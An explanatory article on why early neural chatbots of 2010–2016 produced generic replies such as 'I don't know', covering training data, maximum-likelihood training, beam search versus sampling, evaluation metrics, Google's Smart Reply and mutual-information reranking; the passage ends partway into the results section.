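# Why early neural chatbots gave generic replies, and what was done about it

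## Chatbots learned from Twitter and film subtitles, 2010 to 2015

A neural chatbot is a program that converses using a neural network, a statistical model whose millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, are set by training on examples. In 2015 several research groups trained such programs on millions of exchanges from Twitter and film subtitles, without writing rules about what to say. The replies were mostly fluent and often apt, but the programs answered many different messages with the same few empty sentences, most often "I don't know". A reply that fits almost any message and adds nothing to the conversation is called generic, though papers also call it universal, bland, dull or safe. Researchers blamed the training conversations, the quantity that training maximises, and the way a program picks one reply from the many its model allows, and they proposed a remedy for each.

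Chatbots are much older. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA (1966) imitated a psychotherapist with simple rules that rephrased the user's statements or asked questions. MegaHAL, which Hutchens and Alder built in 1998, drew word statistics from a mixture of texts, produced many candidate replies and returned the one with the highest entropy, roughly the least predictable. The neural chatbots of 2015 did nearly the opposite. *A Survey of Available Corpora for Building Data-Driven Dialogue Systems* (Serban, Lowe and colleagues, 2015) suggests that programs like ELIZA and MegaHAL found few commercial uses partly because they had no goal. The lack of a goal also makes them hard to test, because there is no result to check as definite as whether a ticket was booked.

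### Replying as translation

Twitter gave chatbot builders something they had lacked before, a huge stock of short written conversations on all kinds of subjects, with each reply linked to the post it answers. In *Data-Driven Response Generation in Social Media*, Ritter, Cherry and Dolan (2011) used the opening post and first reply from about 1.3 million of these conversations. They had first described this corpus in 2010. They trained a translation program on the pairs, treating posts as the source language and replies as the target.

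Translation programs of that period used a table of phrase pairs, each with a probability counted from example texts, and a language model, which rates how well-formed a string of words is. The program searched for the output that scored best on both. The same method can be used for conversation because phrases in a message can correspond to phrases in the reply. For example, someone on Twitter writes that they are making soup and that it smells gorgeous, and a friend answers, "I'll bet it looks delicious too!" A phrase table can pair "smells" with "looks" and "gorgeous" with "delicious".

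Still, Ritter and colleagues found the task harder than translating between languages, for reasons that also apply to the neural systems that came later. Unlike a sentence and its translation, a post and its reply don't mean the same thing, so one post can draw a very wide range of replies, and few phrases in a post correspond reliably to phrases in the reply. A word in a post is often most strongly associated with the same word in the reply, so an unmodified translation program learned to repeat the post's words. It answered the soup post with "i'm slowly making this soup ...... and you smell gorgeous!" Ritter and colleagues had to remove phrase pairs in which one phrase contained the other, and penalise overlap in the rest.

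The other problem was that a post and its reply each contain large parts that correspond to nothing in the other. Translation programs begin by linking each word to its counterpart. When Ritter and colleagues kept only the links that held in both directions, they had 14 per sentence pair in a French-English collection but only 1.7 per pair on Twitter. They replaced word links with a method that took every possible pairing of short phrases, tested whether the two appeared together across the whole corpus more often than expected by chance, and kept the five million strongest pairs. Among the highest-ranked were "my birthday" with "happy birthday" and "wish me luck" with "good luck".

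Ritter and colleagues tested the translation system by showing crowd workers 200 posts per comparison, each with two replies, and asking which reply was better. The workers preferred the translation system to two retrieval systems, which copy an existing reply from the training data, in 64.5% and 59.3% of cases. They preferred it to replies written by people about 15% of the time. Ritter and colleagues also compared the system with replies drawn at random from those that occurred at least twice in the data, because a short, common reply such as "lol" might pass as an answer to nearly anything. The workers preferred the translation system in 88% of those comparisons. This shows that they did not find replies good just because they were common, but it is weaker evidence against common replies chosen to fit the post, since a random one will often not fit.

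### The sequence-to-sequence model

A phrase table stores "good luck" and "best of luck" as unrelated entries, so nothing learned about one helps with the other, and making replies depend on earlier turns as well would make the table unmanageably large. Neural networks represent each word as a list of numbers, called its embedding, and words that occur in similar settings end up with similar lists. Sordoni, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Neural Network Approach to Context-Sensitive Generation of Conversational Responses*, were, as far as they knew, the first to use such a network for open-ended conversation. Their network scored up to 1,000 candidate replies from a translation system like Ritter's, or from a retrieval system, rather than writing its own. The scores took into account both the message and the turn before it. Crowd workers preferred the result to plain translation by 3.1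 percentage points and to plain retrieval by 5.3. Both gains were real but small; human replies led a strengthened translation system by 13.6 points.

The obvious next step was to let the network write the reply itself, and the design for this again came from translation. *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) described a sequence-to-sequence model, a two-part neural network that reads one string of words and writes another, one word at a time.

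The encoder reads the message one word at a time and keeps a list of numbers called its hidden state. At each word, it computes a new state from the old state and the word's embedding. The usual type of network for this, the long short-term memory (LSTM), has internal gates that let information survive over many words. After the last word, the hidden state serves as a summary of the whole message. In Sutskever and colleagues' model, this summary was 8,000 numbers long, whatever the length of the sentence.

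The decoder starts from that summary. It computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary (80,000 words, in their case) as the first word of the output. Once the program has settled on a word, that word goes back in as input, the hidden state changes, and the decoder computes a fresh set of probabilities for the next position. The vocabulary includes an end marker, so stopping has a probability too. Write x for the message and y₁, y₂, …, yₙ for the words of a reply, the last of them being the end marker. The probability of the whole reply is then the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the message and the words before it:

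p(reply | message) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

This formula is not specific to translation. *A Neural Conversational Model* (Vinyals and Le, 2015) applied it to conversation without changing the design. *Neural Responding Machine for Short-Text Conversation* (Shang, Lu and Li, 2015) did much the same for Chinese. A single summary can lose details of the message, so the latter paper also used attention, in which the decoder forms a new weighted mixture of the encoder's states before each word.

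Five judges rated the Chinese system's replies to 110 posts. They rated 39.3% of the best version's replies suitable and 37.1% neutral, compared with 29.8% and 38.7% for a retrieval system. For a translation system, only 5.6% were suitable. Shang and colleagues counted suitable and neutral replies together and reported appropriate replies to over 75% of posts. That figure includes an unknown share of generic replies, because judges used "neutral" for replies that fitted the post but were too general. For example, "Unbelievable!" was a neutral reply to a post about the number of players in the Italian penalty area.

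Training is by maximum likelihood, which means adjusting the weights so that the model gives the highest possible probability to the replies in its training data. The procedure takes a message with its real reply, feeds the real words into the decoder one after another, and notes at each position the probability that the decoder gave to the word that came next. The sum of the logarithms of these probabilities is log p(reply | message). The procedure then nudges every weight in the direction that raises this sum, and goes on to the next examples, many millions of times. Over a training set of N pairs the quantity to maximise is

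(1/N) × Σ log p(reply | message)

Suppose, for example, that the training data contain the question "What are you doing?" a hundred times, with the reply "Nothing" five times and a different reply each of the other ninety-five times. The model that maximises the likelihood reproduces these frequencies, giving "Nothing" a probability of 5% and every other reply 1%. The objective contains no term for whether a reply is interesting, is true, or keeps the conversation going.

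### Getting one reply out of the model

A trained model only produces probabilities. Decoding is the procedure that turns them into one reply, and the early systems could do it in more than one way.

Greedy decoding takes the most probable word at each position and never revises its earlier choices. Suppose that sixty of the hundred answers above begin with "I'm" and then all differ. Greedy decoding picks "I'm", follows the most probable continuation, and produces one of those sixty answers, which has a probability of 1%, even though the most probable reply is "Nothing".

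Beam search keeps a fixed number B of partial replies instead of one. At each step it extends each of them with every word in the vocabulary and discards all but the B most probable results. When a reply receives the end marker, the program moves it to a list of finished replies, and it finally picks the most probable reply on that list. With B set to ten, the program keeps "Nothing" alongside "I'm" and chooses it at the end because its probability, 5%, is the highest. Beam search can still miss the most probable reply if the opening words are improbable enough to be discarded, but a wider beam, meaning a larger B, usually comes closer. Sutskever and colleagues got most of the benefit in translation from a beam of two. Shang and colleagues used ten. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, used 200, and noted that greedy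 decoding can give more varied replies because its search makes more errors.

Sampling draws each word at random according to its probability. In the invented case, it returns "Nothing" five times in a hundred, as the people did. But it sometimes draws a poor word, and every later word then has to follow from it.

Searching for the most probable output makes sense in translation because good translations of a sentence resemble one another. Chatbot builders adopted this method along with the translation model. Real models generalise across millions of messages instead of storing counts for each question, so the example illustrates the mechanism but doesn't prove that it made real systems dull.

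### The conversations

Sordoni and colleagues gathered 127 million triples from three months of Twitter in 2012. Each triple is a context, a message and a reply, with the context and reply written by the same person. They cut these to 29 million by keeping only those that contained at least one frequent word pair, and trained their networks on 4 million. Li and colleagues later trained on 23 million triples from the same three months.

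Twitter conversation is short (140 characters at most in those years), colloquial and not very orderly. Ritter and colleagues noticed many replies that ignored the post, such as greetings from someone who had not been in touch for a while, and had to remove these by hand to make a fair comparison with human replies. Crowd workers' ratings, collected for Sordoni and colleagues, give a rough measure of quality. Of about 33,000 of the triples rated on a scale of one to five, only 4,232, about one in eight, averaged four or better.

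The corpus from Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter, held 4.4 million post-reply pairs but only about 220,000 different posts, so each post had about 20 different replies on average. The Cornell Movie-Dialogue Corpus, made from film scripts, was much smaller. It had 220,000 excerpts and 300,000 utterances, so many of the excerpts are a single line.

The other large English source was OpenSubtitles, which Tiedemann (2007) announced in *OPUS-corpus news*. It was made for translation research rather than conversation, with subtitles of the same film lined up in several languages. Most of the files were scans from DVDs and often contained misread characters. By the 2011 release, it had grown to 1.22 billion sentence fragments in 54 languages, according to OPUS's *OpenSubtitles2011* page. Vinyals and Le trained on 62 million sentences from it, or 923 million words and punctuation marks.

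A subtitle file gives the text and the time to show it, but does not name the speaker or mark where one speaker stops and another starts. Vinyals and Le therefore assumed that consecutive sentences came from different characters, and trained their model to predict each sentence from the one before, so each line served as both a reply and a message. Li and colleagues did the same with 60 to 70 million lines, but pointed out that two successive lines may come from the same character or from different scenes. They thought the corpus too unreliable for testing, so they took their test pairs from film scripts, which name the speakers.

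It is uncertain how often the assumption fails in films. In *Hierarchical RNN with Static Sentence-Level Attention for Text-Based Speaker Change Detection*, Meng, Mou and Jin (2017) found that the speaker changed at only 25% of the boundaries between sentences in transcripts of nearly 3,000 episodes of CNN talk shows. Talk-show guests speak at greater length than most film characters, so the share is probably higher in films, but a large part of the 62 million "exchanges" must have been one person continuing to speak.

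Lison and Bibauw (2017), in *Not All Dialogues are Created Equal*, list further defects in film dialogue. It is full of names and references that make sense only to someone watching the film, and a substantial part of it consists of lines like "Perhaps" and "I don't know", which suit most situations. When a line has no real connection with the one before it, a model trained by maximum likelihood can do no better than predict lines that are common in films generally. Researchers later tried to filter out these unconnected pairs.

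### Scoring a conversation

Anyone who wanted to compare two of these systems needed a number, and three were in common use.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts real replies it has not seen. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per word. A perplexity of 17 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 17 equally likely words, so lower is better. Vinyals and Le reached 17 on subtitles, compared with 28 for a simple model that predicts each word from the four before it. But perplexity does not evaluate the reply that decoding selects, so a model can predict real replies rather well and still have "I don't know" as its most probable answer to everything. Shang and colleagues rejected perplexity because it does not show whether a reply is natural or related to the post.

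BLEU comes from translation, and compares the program's output with a reference, a version that a person wrote. For each length n from one to four it takes the share Pₙ of the n-word sequences in the output that also occur in the reference. The score is the geometric mean of the four shares, with a factor b that lowers it when the output is too short:

BLEU = b × (P₁ × P₂ × P₃ × P₄)^(1/4)

Papers usually multiply this by 100. If no four-word sequence matches, the score is zero, unless the software adds a small constant.

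Distinct-n measures variety without needing a reference reply. Li and colleagues counted the different single words (distinct-1) and the different two-word sequences (distinct-2) in all of a system's replies, and divided each count by the total number of words. A hundred copies of "I don't know" contain three different words among three hundred, which gives a distinct-1 of 0.01. The measure detects repetition but not whether replies make sense, so random strings of words would score very well. Scores also fall as the amount of text grows, because common words recur, so only outputs of about the same size can be compared fairly.

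Early comparisons relied mostly on BLEU, which suits conversation badly because it compares a program's reply with a reference reply, and one reference can't represent every sensible answer. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a person who suggests going to see a film. In the real answer, the other person hated that stuff and wanted to do something active. A program that agrees and mentions that the film about Turing is out replies sensibly but scores zero. Shang and colleagues had made the same point with a post about eating a fish sandwich, where one reader asks which restaurant and another objects that it is eleven in the morning.

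To score against a wider range of replies, Sordoni and colleagues searched Twitter for other replies to similar messages, had people rate them, and kept the good ones. This gave an average of 3.58 references for each test item. A human reply scored against the remaining references still got a BLEU of only 6.08, compared with 3.21 for the translation system and 0.33 for random replies. The three scores are in the right order, but the human score is less than a fifth of the 34.8 that Sutskever and colleagues' program reached in translating English into French.

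Liu and colleagues tested the measure against human ratings. They took 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from a technical help forum for Ubuntu, and gathered five replies to each. One reply was chosen at random, three came from different programs and one came from a person. Twenty-five volunteers from their computer science department rated how appropriate each reply was, from one to five. Liu and colleagues left out two raters who agreed too little with the rest, then computed how closely each automatic score followed the human ratings, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement in rank order and 0 means none.

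On Twitter, the two-word version of BLEU had the highest correlation with human ratings, at 0.36. The usual four-word version reached 0.34, but only because of the small added constant, since just four of the replies scored meaningfully above zero. On the Ubuntu conversations, no measure had a correlation that differed reliably from zero. The ratings from two halves of the human panel correlated with each other at about 0.95. Part of the two-word version's modest correlation on Twitter came from punctuation and small function words, which carry little of the meaning. Removing them lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.20.

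The experiment was small, with a hundred replies from each source, and it tested BLEU on single replies. BLEU did better on whole test sets, which its inventors meant it for and where much of the noise averages out. Sordoni and colleagues found that BLEU ranked their systems in the same order as the crowd workers did. Ritter and colleagues found the same in all but one comparison, in which a retrieval system scored higher than translation on BLEU. So a BLEU score from these years is some evidence of which of two systems is better, but very little evidence of whether a given reply is good.

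Human ratings can be flawed too, because a generic reply can get full marks if raters are asked only whether it is appropriate. Liu and colleagues asked about appropriateness but chose not to ask whether a reply was informative, because they thought this was not necessarily important in Twitter chat.

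## The first reports of generic replies, 2015 to 2016

The earliest remarks on generic replies were a sentence or two in papers on other subjects. In a paper submitted in December 2014, Sordoni and colleagues wrote that their system's replies were often plausible but tended to be "generic or commonplace". For example, when a Twitter user wrote that they were enjoying the summer and working, and asked "what about you?", the system replied "that's good! nothing much just listening to music and you?" Its longer replies were worse, because they often contradicted themselves or drifted off the subject.

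Shang and colleagues noticed in March 2015 that their Weibo models gave general replies and rarely included details such as names. They were contrasting these models with their retrieval system, which copied details from other conversations and got them wrong. It once addressed the writer of a post as WenShan, somebody else's name. The models gave general replies even though Shang and colleagues had already deleted trivial ones like "wow" from the training data.

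### Vinyals and Le's chatbot

Vinyals and Le at Google built the system that made neural chatbots widely known. They trained one version on chats between computer users and a company's IT helpdesk, and another on film subtitles. The helpdesk version was the smaller of the two, with one LSTM layer of 1,024 memory cells, a vocabulary of 20,000 words and 30 million words of training text. Its perplexity was 8, compared with 18 for an n-gram model, which predicts each word from the few before it. In the published conversations, it asked for the operating system and the error message and sent the user to a web page, and in one case the user replied that everything now worked. It also asked a user who had just mentioned Linux whether the machine ran Windows XP or Windows 7.

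The subtitle version had two layers of 4,096 cells and a vocabulary of 100,000 words. Its perplexity was 17, compared with 28 for the n-gram model. Vinyals and Le used greedy decoding and published several pages of conversation with the model. Its replies correctly stated that the sky is blue, that cats can't fly, and that a cat has four legs, but gave a spider three. When a user gave the name David and then asked for it, the model replied correctly. It replied "to serve the greater good" when asked about the purpose of life, but "i don't know" when asked about the purpose of emotions.

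The model did worst in a long conversation about morality. The user asks roughly a dozen times, in different ways, what morality is and how to behave. Four of the model's nineteen replies are versions of "I don't know", among them "i don't know what ethics is" and "i'm sorry, i don't know what else to say". Most of the others are evasive but not generic. "You're not a cop" and "i'm not ashamed of being a philosopher!" would fit very few conversations, and both sound like lines from a film. The chatbot is often evasive and sometimes generic in these samples, but Vinyals and Le chose them, so we can't infer how often it gave such replies overall.

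Vinyals and Le criticized their own model for giving "simple, short, sometimes unsatisfying answers". They thought its lack of a consistent personality was perhaps a bigger problem. For example, it replied that it was a lawyer when asked about its job and a doctor when asked what it did.

They also compared it with CleverBot, an older chatbot that they described as rule-based, on 200 questions. Four people judged each pair of answers, and a result counted if at least three of them agreed. The neural model won on 97 questions and CleverBot on 60, with 20 ties and 23 disagreements. A model could easily beat CleverBot by staying on the subject. When asked whether a cat can fly, for example, CleverBot asked for the name of the user's husband. The comparison is therefore little evidence about generic replies.

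In their abstract, Vinyals and Le wrote that the model conversed well "despite optimizing the wrong objective function". They explained that people usually talk to exchange information and have aims beyond the next sentence, while maximum-likelihood training only rewards predicting that sentence. They made this point about conversation in general, not to explain the reply "I don't know".

### The most probable replies and the sampled ones

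Serban, Sordoni and colleagues (2015), a group led from the University of Montreal, looked at the fault more closely in *Building End-To-End Dialogue Systems Using Generative Hierarchical Neural Network Models*. They used a design called a hierarchical recurrent encoder-decoder (HRED), in which one network summarises each utterance, a second combines these summaries into a running summary of the conversation, and a third uses that to write the next utterance. They hoped this would help the model keep track of what the speakers had already established.

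Their data came from film scripts, cut into about 196,000 training triples in which one character speaks, another answers, and the first speaks again. Because this collection was small, they first trained some of the models on 5.5 million question-and-answer pairs from subtitles. The extra training lowered HRED's perplexity from 36.6 to 27.1, compared with 53.3 for the best n-gram model. An ordinary recurrent network scored almost the same as HRED, so the hierarchical design itself made almost no difference.

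Serban and colleagues then used beam search to approximate the most probable third utterance. Many of the results made sense, but most were generic, such as "I don't know" or "I'm sorry". These examples come from the version with the lowest perplexity, so better prediction had not fixed the problem. The ordinary recurrent network also gave mostly generic replies. The problem disappeared when they sampled replies instead. The samples contained many topic-specific words and often stayed on topic.

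They suggested three causes for the generic replies:

- There may have been too little data, so that the models learned only the most frequent utterances. Conversation needs more data than most language tasks because so many different replies are possible.
- Most of the words and marks in the data were punctuation and pronouns. Training gives each one equal weight, so these dominate the adjustments to the model, which makes it hard to learn about topics.
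- Two utterances may be too little context to determine a third.

All three may well be true, but the first two, as stated, are hard to reconcile with the sampling result. A model that had learned only the most frequent utterances would also produce them when sampled, and a model that had learned nothing about topics could not stay on topic. The comparison is limited, though, because Serban and colleagues reported no counts of generic replies under either method, and nobody rated whether the samples were good replies.

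The real lines from the film scripts were not always better than the model's. In one of the four published examples, a character says "oh" and another asks "what's the matter, honey?" The model's most probable reply is "i don't know", and the reply in the film is "oh". In another example, someone is about to leave, and the model's reply is "i'll see you tomorrow", while the script has "yeah".

Serban and colleagues believed they were the first to discuss the problem in detail. They also noted that if a system's most probable replies consist largely of pronouns and punctuation, it can score on measures like BLEU by matching the pronouns and punctuation in the real reply, whatever that reply is about. In their late-2015 survey of dialogue data, they linked HRED's generic replies to the fact that it wrote them alone, without a translation system. But Sordoni and colleagues' replies were also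 commonplace, and those came from a translation system, with a neural network only helping to rank them.

### "I love you" from an email assistant

Google met the same problem while developing Smart Reply, a feature that suggested three short replies to a message. It was released in November 2015 in Google's email app Inbox. Its core was a sequence-to-sequence model trained on real email replies. According to Google Research's *Computer, respond to this email* (2015), an early prototype suggested "I love you" in response to seemingly anything.

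The engineers found that "Thanks", "Sounds good" and "I love you" were all very common in the data, and that the model suggested them when an email gave no strong sign of what the reply should be. This is expected, because if an email carries almost no information about its reply, the probability of each reply given the email is close to its probability in email generally, and the most common reply ranks first. Alex Gawley, the product manager for Gmail, explained in The New Yorker's *Google’s New Autoreply Sounds Great!!!!* (2015) that the people testing the system inside Google were affectionate and often wrote "I love you" in their emails.

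Google's first remedy was to divide the probability of a reply by some measure of how common it is overall:

score = p(reply | email) / p(reply)

For example, if "I love you" makes up 3% of all replies and also has a probability of 3% after an email about lunch, its score is 1. "Noon works for me" might have a probability of 1% after that email but only 0.01% overall, for a score of 100. In October 2015, Li and colleagues proposed a similar correction for chatbots, derived from information theory.

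*Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016) describes the finished system and calls this correction light. It gives the example of the message "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?" Before the correction, the ten best replies included "Yes!", which would fit many emails, and "What time?", the only one that was not an acceptance. Afterwards, both were gone and all ten replies were acceptances, such as "Sure, I'll be there" and "Yes, I can be there". The correction made the replies more specific but not more varied, so Google had to solve the lack of variety separately.

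It did so by restricting what the model could suggest. Kannan and colleagues started from a few million of the most frequent sentences in email replies. A program grouped these by meaning, beginning with about a hundred groups that people had defined by hand, such as ways of saying thank you. Human raters checked the result. The model then scored replies from this list instead of composing its own. No two suggestions could come from the same group. If the best suggestions included an acceptance but no refusal, the system searched again among refusals and put one in third place. For the meeting, the user saw "Sure, I'll be there", "Yes, I can" and "Sorry, I won't be able to make it tomorrow". When Kannan and colleagues switched off these rules for variety, users tapped suggestions about 7.5% less often.

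Smart Reply also offered suggestions for only about 11% of messages, using a separate network to estimate whether a message was likely to get a short reply from a phone. By 2016, people were using it for 10% of the replies they sent from Inbox on mobile devices. Much of this success came from measures that an open-ended chatbot can't take, since a chatbot has to reply to every message and can't offer a choice of three. Fortune (2026) reported that Gmail's version, renamed Suggested Replies in January 2026, writes replies to match the user's tone and style.

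In one test, Kannan and colleagues took real emails whose true reply was on the list and checked how often each method ranked that reply in its top ten. The model did so for 48% of the emails. A method that ignored the email and always ranked the replies by how common they were did so for 32%. Using the email's content clearly helped, but replies were repetitive enough that the ten most common ones on the list covered almost a third of these cases.

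### Data, objective or decoding

People who described the problem of generic replies in these years often did not separate its causes. The engineer Denny Britz, in his tutorial *Deep Learning for Chatbots, Part 1* (KDnuggets, 2016), attributed it partly to the data and partly to the "training objective/algorithm". Google Research wrote that the prototype had done "exactly what we'd trained it to do", which was to generate likely replies. Lowe similarly wrote in his slides, *The Problem(s) with Neural Chatbots*, that most models are trained to predict the most likely next utterance, and that some utterances are likely in any context.

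In maximum-likelihood training, a model learns only to estimate how likely each reply is. Choosing the most likely reply is a decoding method, which the programmer selects separately.

The earlier example with "Nothing" showed how much this decision matters. Suppose, in a similar case, that people reply "I don't know" to a certain message 5% of the time. Another 47 replies, each specific to the message, have a probability of 2% each, and a few rarer ones share the last 1%. If a model has learned these probabilities perfectly, "I don't know" comes up once in twenty times when the program samples a reply, and every time when it picks the most probable one.

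The effect is worse over a whole conversation or test set. If each of a thousand messages has its own 47 specific replies but the same 5% chance of "I don't know", people would say "I don't know" about fifty times. A program that always picks the most probable reply would say it a thousand times, even though the model's probabilities are correct for every message.

The outcome depends on how many good replies there are. If a generic reply has probability g, and K specific replies share the rest equally, then the generic one is the most probable when

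g > (1 − g) / K, which is the same as g > 1 / (K + 1)

With four equally likely specific replies, people would have to say "I don't know" more than 20% of the time for it to be the most likely reply. With 47, just over 2% is enough. This is why choosing the most likely output works for translation, where good answers are fewer and more alike, but can fail in conversation. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel later made the same argument for language models in general in *MAP's not dead yet* (2023).

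The example also helps distinguish the three suspected causes, because each has a different effect. The table shows how often "I don't know" would follow the message in four invented cases. Specific replies share the remaining probability, and none has more than 2% in any case.

| Case | People | Sampled replies | Most probable reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is perfect | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| People themselves are evasive | 40% | 40% | 100% |
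| Training has exaggerated the generic reply | 5% | 40% | 100% |
| People rarely say it | 1% | 1% | 0% |

If the data are the cause, people already give generic replies often, and a model that imitates them accurately will too. If training is the cause, samples from the model are more generic than the conversations it learned from. If decoding is the cause, the samples are about as varied as people's replies, and only the replies the program picks are generic. The last column doesn't separate the first three cases, so a chatbot's most probable replies are not enough to identify the cause.

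By this test, Serban and colleagues' comparison points to decoding, since their samples were varied and their most probable replies were not. Shang and colleagues had smaller evidence of the same kind. They widened their beam from 10 to 500 and kept only the best reply for each different first word. For a post by someone on their first day as a vegetarian, the five published results ranged from encouragement to a joke about eating up to have enough energy for a diet. The model had given reasonable probabilities to quite different replies, but showing only the most probable one would have hidden this. Eikema and Aziz later found in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (2020) that machine translation models reproduced the statistics of their data well but beam search departed from them.

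However, the possible causes can also work together. Suppose a weak model can't distinguish between ten kinds of message, each with its own 47 specific replies. It has to spread its probability over all 470, so each falls from 2% to 0.2%, while "I don't know" stays at 5% because it follows all ten kinds. Sampling would still produce "I don't know" only one time in twenty, although many of the other replies would now belong to the wrong message. But "I don't know" would be twenty-five times as likely as the best specific reply, up from two and a half times. Too little data or context could therefore make the most probable reply more generic without making sampled replies more generic, so part of Serban and colleagues' explanation could still be right. This would also explain why uninformative emails got the reply "I love you".

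Vinyals and Le's complaint about the objective is different because it would apply even to the perfect model in the first row. That model produces "I don't know" as often as people do, including when a more useful reply was available, and maximum-likelihood training does nothing to correct this.

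## Scoring replies by mutual information, 2015 to 2016

In October 2015, Li and colleagues, from Stanford and Microsoft Research, released what they believed was the first work on the lack of variety in neural text generation. They proposed ranking replies by how strongly each one depends on the message, so that replies that are common whatever the message lose their advantage.

They began by looking at the replies that the usual method rejects. They trained a four-layer sequence-to-sequence model on 20 million pairs of subtitle lines, ran a beam search with a beam of 200, and examined the whole list of candidates instead of only the winner. The list ranks replies by their average log-probability per word, so a number nearer zero means a more probable reply. These are some of the candidates for "What is your name?":

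| Reply | Average log-probability |
|---|---|
| I don't know. | −0.91 |
| I don't know! | −0.92 |
| I don't know, sir. | −0.92 |
| Oh, my god! | −0.97 |
| My name is Robert. | −1.55 |
| My name is John. | −1.58 |
| My name's John. | −1.59 |

The first four were at the top of the list, and Li and colleagues picked the other three by hand from much further down. The list for "How old are you?" was similar. "I don't know" (−0.79) and "I'm fine" (−1.06) ranked well above "Twenty-five" (−1.64).

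Film characters have hundreds of different names, so the specific answers split their probability among them, as in the earlier example. Li gave much the same explanation in his thesis, *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), saying that dull replies resemble one another while interesting ones are all different.

Li and colleagues also found that the phrase "I don't know" occurred in 0.45% of the sentences in their subtitle data, which they considered a lot for such varied text. When the trained model replied to lines from film scripts, 32% of its replies were one of four stock sentences: "Oh my god", "I don't think that is a good idea", "I don't know" and "I don't know what you are talking about". The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the first covers a single phrase and the second covers four whole replies. But the other stock sentences would have to be extraordinarily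 common in films to close the gap, so the model's replies were probably far more generic than its training data. Beam search selected all of these replies, so they can't show whether training or decoding was responsible.

### Two versions of the score

Li and colleagues blamed the use of likelihood, which takes into account how probable a reply is given the message but not how probable the message is given the reply. They replaced it with mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. Write S for the message (the source) and T for the reply (the target). For one message and one reply, the measure is

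log [ p(S, T) / (p(S) × p(T)) ]

Here p(S, T) is the probability that the two occur together. If the reply had nothing to do with the message, this would equal p(S) × p(T), and the score would be zero. Since p(S, T) is also p(S) × p(T|S), the p(S) cancels and leaves log p(T|S) − log p(T). This is the logarithm of the ratio that Google used in Smart Reply. Li and colleagues added a weight λ to control the size of the penalty for common replies:

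log p(T|S) − λ log p(T)

With λ at 0, this is the ordinary log-probability, and with λ at 1 it is the full mutual information.

In the earlier example, "I don't know" had a probability of 5% after a certain message, and each of 47 specific replies had 2%. Suppose that "I don't know" also makes up 0.0045 of all replies, and one of the specific replies only 0.00001. The specific reply then has the higher score when

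log 0.02 − λ log 0.00001 > log 0.05 − λ log 0.0045

Rearranging gives λ > log(0.05 / 0.02) / log(0.0045 / 0.00001), which is about 0.15. A light penalty is enough because the generic reply was only 2.5 times as probable as the specific one after this message, but is 450 times as common overall. For the weak model in the same example, which gave each specific reply a probability of 0.2%, λ must exceed about 0.53.

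The second version of the score comes from Bayes' theorem, which relates the probability of a reply given a message to the probability of the message given the reply:

log p(T) = log p(T|S) + log p(S) − log p(S|T)

Substituting this into the first version produces a term, −λ log p(S), that is the same for every reply to a given message. It can't affect the ranking, and dropping it leaves

(1 − λ) log p(T|S) + λ log p(S|T)

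The new term, p(S|T), measures how well someone could guess the message from the reply. "My name is Robert" suggests a question about a name, while "I don't know" could follow almost anything. In the example, learning that the reply was "I don't know" makes the message about 11 times as probable as before (0.05 / 0.0045), while learning the specific reply makes the message 2,000 times as probable (0.02 / 0.00001).

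### Training stayed the same

Li and colleagues trained their models by maximum likelihood, as before, and used mutual information only to choose replies, even though the term "objective function" in their paper's title suggests a new way of training. Speech recognition researchers had trained models to maximise mutual information since the 1980s, but Li and colleagues gave two reasons for not doing so. Training a sequence-to-sequence model on mutual information was difficult in practice, and they wanted to try different values of λ without training a new model each time.

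This makes their experiment more informative about what caused the generic replies. If a different way of choosing gets better replies from the same chatbot, the chatbot must already have given those replies a reasonable probability. Li and colleagues thought they were correcting the objective, but any improvement would also be evidence that decoding was part of the problem. They knew that sampling would also make replies more varied, but they preferred to look for a proper objective rather than "cope with an inadequate one and add noise to it".

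### Why neither score worked directly

The two versions are equivalent on paper, but each caused its own practical problem.

The first version needs p(T), the probability of a reply when the message is unknown, which comes from a language model. The model gives low probabilities to both rare and ungrammatical replies, so subtracting log p(T) rewards both. Suppose a garbled string has a probability of one in a hundred million after the message and one in a trillion overall. With λ at 1, it scores log 10,000, or 9.2, while the good specific reply scores log 2,000, or 7.6. With λ at 0.5, the good reply scores much higher. Li and colleagues expected any λ below 1 to prevent the problem, because p(T|S) should penalise bad grammar more than the subtraction rewards it, but in practice some ungrammatical replies still got through.

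Their solution was to penalise only the first few words of the reply. The language model's log-probability for a whole reply is a sum with one term per word, and they kept the terms up to a fixed position and dropped the rest. They had two reasons for targeting the early words:

- The first words largely determine how a reply continues. Once a decoder has produced "I don't", few continuations are specific to the message, so a penalty there does more for variety than a later one.
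- The message has less influence on the decoder as the reply gets longer, because the decoder also takes in each word it has already produced. The language model's penalty would therefore dominate towards the end, and this is where Li and colleagues saw most of the bad grammar, especially in long replies.

This change let the program calculate the score word by word during beam search. A penalty that faded gradually did no better than one that stopped suddenly.

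The second version has no such problem with grammar, but it can't guide the search. To calculate p(S|T), Li and colleagues trained a second sequence-to-sequence model with messages and replies swapped, and this model needs a complete reply as its input. Scoring every possible reply is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 3 × 10²³ strings of five words. They therefore used the ordinary model with a beam of 200 to produce candidates, most of them grammatical, and then reranked them with both models.

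The list has to be long because many of its entries are near-copies. The top three entries for "What is your name?" were all versions of "I don't know", so a short list might not contain any names. However, a beam of 200 was more than necessary on Twitter. A beam of 20 still produced 173 candidates on average, because finished replies leave the beam and make room for others. Cutting the beam from 200 to 20 lowered BLEU only from 5.90 to 5.76, although the paper's main results give 5.22 for the beam of 200.

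Both versions also included a bonus for length, because every extra word lowers a reply's probability, which favors short replies. Li and colleagues automatically chose the values of this bonus and λ that gave the highest BLEU on a separate set of conversations. In the second version, the chosen values gave the two models roughly equal weight.

### Results on Twitter and film dialogue

The Twitter test used 2,114 conversations, each with several reference replies. The two translation systems, Ritter's and Sordoni's, were trained on about 50 million examples, and the neural systems on 23 million.

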